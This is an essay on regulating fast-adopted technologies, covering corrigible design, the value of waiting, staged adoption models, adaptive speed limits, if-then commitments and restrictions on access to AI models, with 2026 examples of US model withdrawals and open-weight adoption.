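Cleaning indoor air requires less knowledge of a hazard than most precautions do. A government has to estimate the damage a product might do before it can tax the product accordingly, and a laboratory that promises to stop at a warning sign has to know what the sign will look like. Policies that require less advance knowledge should work better when AI leaves people less time to learn about a hazard.

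### The price of corrigibility

Collingridge advised making corrigible (correctable) decisions. Croy reports that he considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling list other versions of the advice, such as avoiding very large units and choosing designs whose performance suffers little from error.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Suppose a company can build a factory that makes only a new coating, or pay $12 million more for one that can switch to other products. If the coating turns out to be harmful, the company would lose $100 million on the single-purpose factory but spend only $20 million converting the flexible one. Flexibility would then save $80 million, so the extra $12 million is worth paying if the chance of harm is above 12/80, or 15%.

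Croy's objection about the car of 1908 applies here too, since nobody can estimate that chance while the coating is new. Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with its surroundings. He was partly right, because engineers could work out the cost of conversion from the factory's plans. But a developer wants the benefits to exceed the costs, and even if some mistakes are bound to happen, they may not be frequent or serious enough to justify spending $12 million.

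Croy also criticises the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and there are always practically infinitely many available. People want more useful options, but they can't tell which options are useful without some ability to predict. For urgent goals, such as finding a cure for AIDS or winning the race to the Moon, Croy thinks developers can reasonably accept less flexibility. AI may make this exception more common, since a company or an army that expects its rivals to speed up has more reason to call its own project urgent.

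These objections are strongest when people know nothing. Genus and Stirling suggest that people may learn enough from similar decisions to avoid a big mistake. If manufacturers had to withdraw three of the last ten coatings of this type, the company could use 30% as a rough estimate of the chance of withdrawal and build the flexible factory, even though it doesn't know what might be wrong with this coating.

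The faster a technology is adopted, the more flexibility people have to build into it. In the earlier coating example, the harm took ten years to appear and regulators needed eight more to respond, so people had to be able to give up the coating until year 18. If AI brings the end of feasible control forward to year 3, a flexible design would have to keep the coating changeable six times as long, until year 18. A convertible factory makes it cheaper to stop production, but it doesn't help remove the coating from buildings that already have it.

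De Jong (2025) points out in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that flexible design also requires foresight about which features people will want to change. She adds that in practice flexibility often amounts to only a periodic review, and that it cannot fix some harms. Her example is the large quantum computer, which could undermine the encryption that protects today's communications. That ability is part of the machine's purpose, so its designers cannot make it an adjustable feature. If somebody uses such a machine to read a stolen archive, no later correction can make the archive secret again.

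### What waiting is worth

When people cannot correct a mistake, they may do better to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict the activity. Economists now call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain and people can learn something in the meantime. It arises even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

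Suppose a government has to decide whether to approve a pesticide. Farmers would gain $50 million in each of two five-year periods. But there is a 20% chance that even brief use will contaminate the groundwater permanently, at a cost of $350 million. A study during the first period would settle the question. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, without discounting.

| Decision | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
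|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 100 | −250 | 30 |
| Never approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then approve only if harmless | 50 | 0 | 40 |

In an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, approving now is better than never approving. But waiting is better still, even though it gives up the first period's benefits.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two measures of this advantage. Once the government has decided to wait, the study is worth $40 million, because without it the government would expect a loss from the pesticide in the second period and would never approve it. The freedom to wait raises the value of the government's best choice by only $10 million. Traeger calls the $40 million the "quasi-option value", while the OECD uses that term for the $10 million.

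The example also gives one way to put a dollar value on corrigibility. If the government could prevent the contamination by stopping the spraying after the first period, it should approve the pesticide at once. It would collect $50 million in the first period and have an 80% chance of another $50 million in the second, for an expected value of $90 million. That is $50 million more than the best it can do with the irreversible pesticide.

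Waiting is worth much less if the study misses harmful cases. Its expected value falls by $6 million for every 10% of them the study misses, so approving now becomes the better choice if the study misses more than one in six. A test that caught 80% of harmful pesticides would not justify waiting, even if it raised no false alarms. Faster and cheaper tests strengthen the case for waiting only if they are also accurate.

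A study also has to look for the right harm, and in 1930 nobody would have thought to check whether CFCs damaged the ozone layer. More generally, the OECD points out that delay doesn't help if we can't learn more by waiting. Delay can also cause irreversible damage, as when governments wait for better climate science while the planet warms.

Few researchers have measured the value of waiting in practice, and their results differ widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

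### Adopting a technology while learning its dangers

A government can approve a new technology in some sectors and not others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous flaw. If it does, some sectors can switch back, but others are stuck with it and suffer continuing damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities, since people can do more harm by misusing a more capable tool.

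People in the model learn by waiting. If the technology is dangerous, it reveals this at an average rate λ per year, so each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe. A sector should switch once the yearly gain from the new technology exceeds

μ × λ × η × *loss*

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, η is the probability that the sector could not switch back, and *loss* is the present value of being stuck. The best course is for the safest sectors to switch first and the others to follow as μ falls.

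When a technology improves faster, it can be better to adopt it more slowly. If people discount the future at 4% a year, a loss that starts at $1 million a year and grows forever at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71 million. If the loss grows at 3.8%, its present value is $500 million, which makes a permanent mistake seven times as costly. A short delay gives up only the early benefits, which are small compared with those still to come.

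In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the new technology is dangerous and assume that the danger would become known after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. With the old technology improving at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%.

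The result depends on the damages being large. If they are smaller than the sector's output, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. Even if they are large, faster improvement can justify more adoption at first, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

The example also assumes that the technology improves faster while people learn about its dangers at the same rate as before. If λ is doubled in the 2.6% case, so that people would discover a dangerous technology's hazard after ten years on average, the formula gives full adoption in about 32 years. AI would therefore justify faster adoption if it helped people discover hazards sooner, but could justify slower adoption if it only improved the product.

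Private companies adopt too early in the model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but it would have to differ by sector. A single tax could still let a sector adopt the technology first when most of the damage would fall on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be profitable for a social media company and disastrous for democracy. A government that cannot calculate so many taxes can instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time, which requires only a rough ranking of sectors by danger.

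Collingridge would have distrusted all these probabilities, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the values are hugely uncertain. Their figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate how the model works and are not a timetable.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. For example, a manufacturer might sell a new insulation material to 1,000 homes in the first year and to 10,000 in the second if inspectors find no problem. This rule requires less information because the regulator does not have to discover what the company privately knows or how much it stands to gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other rule gives society a better worst-case result, and the regulator would have no reason to abandon the limit later. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation*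 (2024) reaches a similar result for experiments, with a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on how much of it a company may do.

A speed limit also works well when innovation accelerates, because it is set in calendar time. A company that can design and build ten times faster still has to wait for next year's cap. But the limit works only if the regulator knows which companies to limit and the harm grows with the scale of use. A cap of one release a year would give no protection against a pathogen, which can spread from a single release.

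### What delay costs

Delaying a technology can also cause harm. If a new medicine would save 5,000 lives a year, two more years of testing would mean 10,000 preventable deaths, unless the tests reveal a danger. If regulators had held CFCs back in 1930, many families would have kept refrigerators that ran on toxic ammonia or sulphur dioxide. A general slowdown in biology would also delay protections such as vaccines.

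Thierer makes the fullest case against delay in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that governments should let people experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and should deal with most problems as they arise. This reverses the burden of proof in the strong precautionary principle. He thinks that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes from happening.

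This default requires hardly any forecasting, which suits Collingridge's view that early forecasts fail. It also lets people learn through use. If a product's faults are found mainly after it is sold, and the maker can withdraw it cheaply, selling it sooner reveals the faults sooner. This is a reasonable policy for most software and household goods, even if AI produces them much faster.

Collingridge would have asked first whether anyone could correct a mistake in time. Thierer allows for precaution where a harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but requiring immediate harm excludes slow hazards such as CFCs and asbestos. Permitting products by default works only when the window of control is at least as long as the response time. Fewer products will meet that condition if AI speeds up adoption but not the discovery of harm.

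### Early control, protective technology and agreed warning signs

Parson reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Thierer's. If governments increasingly have to act on risks they understand poorly, he thinks they should be willing to impose controls early and broadly, and to accept some excess control for the sake of precaution. They might restrict research likely to produce dangerous abilities that would be hard to control later, or limit particular uses of a technology before anyone has tried them. His example is the gene-editing kit, which was starting to go on sale for about $200 when he wrote. He thinks the only alternative to intervening before thousands of hobbyists own one is to "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine".

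Since such controls would rest on weak knowledge, officials would need to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learned more. Parson would therefore give expert agencies more authority, including some power to decide which technologies and uses a law covers. He also wants risk assessors to take speculative harms seriously before the evidence meets the usual standards of scientific proof. The assessors would ask how people might want to use a new ability and state their uncertainty openly, in numbers if possible.

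This would shorten the response time, but it would also shift power from elected representatives to experts, and Parson acknowledges the problems of accountability and legitimacy. The arrangement also depends on the agency using its powers well. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues questioned 29 European specialists in AI policy for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They broadly agreed that whether a law lasts will depend more on how officials implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical detail. They wanted citizens to participate more but thought this less likely to happen. The group was small and included few people from industry, but their answers suggest that broad legal powers alone will achieve little.

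Differential technology development aims to influence the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends that funders and governments delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it. A protective technology might make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or provide the same benefits with less risk. For example, a funder could pay for better air filters before research that might make viruses spread more easily.

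Developing protective technologies first requires people to know the general type of danger, though not, for example, the particular virus. They also have to judge which technologies will protect more than they threaten, which is difficult when one discovery can do both. Parson's controls require less of this knowledge but more legal power. The two approaches complement each other, since temporarily restricting dangerous research gives the protective work time to get ahead.

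Acceleration is a problem for this approach even if technologies still arrive in the same order. Suppose that without AI, engineers would perfect a filter in year 20, the virus it stops would become possible to make in year 24, and builders would need three years to install the filter. If AI makes all research ten times faster but installation still takes three years, the filter is ready in year 2 and the virus becomes possible in year 2.4, less than five months later. Funders would have to aim for the date when the filters are in place, and pay for factories and installers as well as research.

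A government or company can also commit in advance to what it will do if a particular warning sign appears. Karnofsky calls these if-then commitments (*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, 2024). For example, if an AI model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help, and delay the model until the safeguards were ready. People who disagree about whether or when the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

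Such a commitment shortens the response time because the debate over what to do happens before the warning. But somebody has to know enough about the hazard to name a sign, and a test has to detect that sign in time. If a sign appears two years before a hazard gets out of control, and the agreed response takes six months, the response can be finished in time. If research were ten times faster, the same sign would appear less than two and a half months ahead, too late for a six-month response. The developers would have to choose an earlier sign or prepare the response in advance. For some hazards, such as mirror life, there may be no reliable sign.

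An AI company can also easily break a promise when keeping it would hurt its business. If the company reaches its own warning sign just before a rival's launch, it has a strong reason to decide that the sign was too cautious. Outside tests and legal penalties make the promise harder to break.

### Limiting access to AI

If researchers in many fields depend on the same AI models, a government could reduce several risks by controlling who may use them, without having to predict which chemical or virus will be dangerous. A model that runs only on its developer's computers suits this approach well, because the developer can refuse a request, check a customer's identity or withdraw the model from everyone at once.

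The United States showed in 2026 how quickly a government can restrict AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order issued that June had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

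This was very fast compared with most of the earlier controls, which took years. The government was also able to reverse the decision, which made it corrigible in Collingridge's terms, but it may not have been a good decision, and the withdrawal may not have prevented any harm. The case also illustrates Parson's worry about accountability. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework in early November.

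People discover AI's own hazards late, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the Collingridge dilemma may be nowhere more apparent than in AI. People also come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed pupils' learning. Laboratories can become just as dependent, so a government that withdrew a model would interrupt vaccine research as well as any dangerous work. A 19-day withdrawal disrupts researchers' work more the longer they have relied on the model.

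Access controls are much weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the developer's permission. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models with published weights because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models.

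The committee chairs were describing entrenchment, which a government can still reverse if it is willing to pay, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are published. A company can delete its own copy, but the developer cannot find and delete everyone else's, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Any test for dangerous abilities therefore has to come before publication. Nobody could recall American open models either, though they might reduce dependence on China.

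Open models also limit what a government gains by restricting closed ones. Suppose a closed model can help design dangerous viruses, and an open model will be able to do the same nine months later. Restricting the closed model delays wide access to that ability by nine months at most. Nine months would be long enough to update the software that screens DNA orders if the suppliers were ready, but far too short to negotiate a treaty.

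Some people want to slow the development of AI itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two 2026 proposals for pacing the most advanced models, one from the AI Futures Project and one from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Slower development would delay many hazards, including ones that nobody has thought of. It would also delay the protective uses of AI, and a limit in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

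### What can wait for better AI

If AI will become much better at research and advice, people might reasonably leave some problems for it to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this for some kinds of work. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for drug candidates by hand today will soon make little difference. They also see limited value in preparing in detail for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late, although they would like a few people to become experts in it.

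Waiting for AI to help with a danger does not work if the danger comes first. AI might let someone make a weapon before it can help a government defend against it. A small group might also use AI to seize power at an intermediate stage of AI development, and would then control any better AI that came later. So MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to work now on reducing the risks from destructive technologies and on preventing extreme concentrations of power.

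Some opportunities to act also disappear early. Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and these norms could affect how large their drone armies become. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and better AI would not necessarily help governments agree much faster.

Rivals may also find it easier to share power while neither knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Before either has a decisive lead in AI, both could gain from a binding agreement to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, but once one has won, it has no reason to sign. This argument doesn't depend on predicting which weapon AI will help to invent. It does depend on finding a way to make the agreement binding, and the history of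 arms control gives little reassurance that this can be done.

People can also act now to make later AI more useful. They can collect good data in important fields, so that developers can train specialised systems sooner. Governments can change purchasing and privacy rules that would stop officials from using advanced AI in an emergency, and officials can learn when to trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think even a few months' gain could matter when events move quickly. They also want wide access to good AI advice, without giving everyone the ability to design biological weapons. If only a few leaders had the best AI advisers, others would struggle to hold them to account.

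For hazards that take years to appear, the most urgent preparation may be to start long studies. A far better AI system in 2036 could design a better ten-year study of a new material's effects on the lungs, but the results would not be ready before 2046. If researchers start a less well-designed study in 2027, they will have ten years of measurements by 2037, and the AI of that time can help interpret them.
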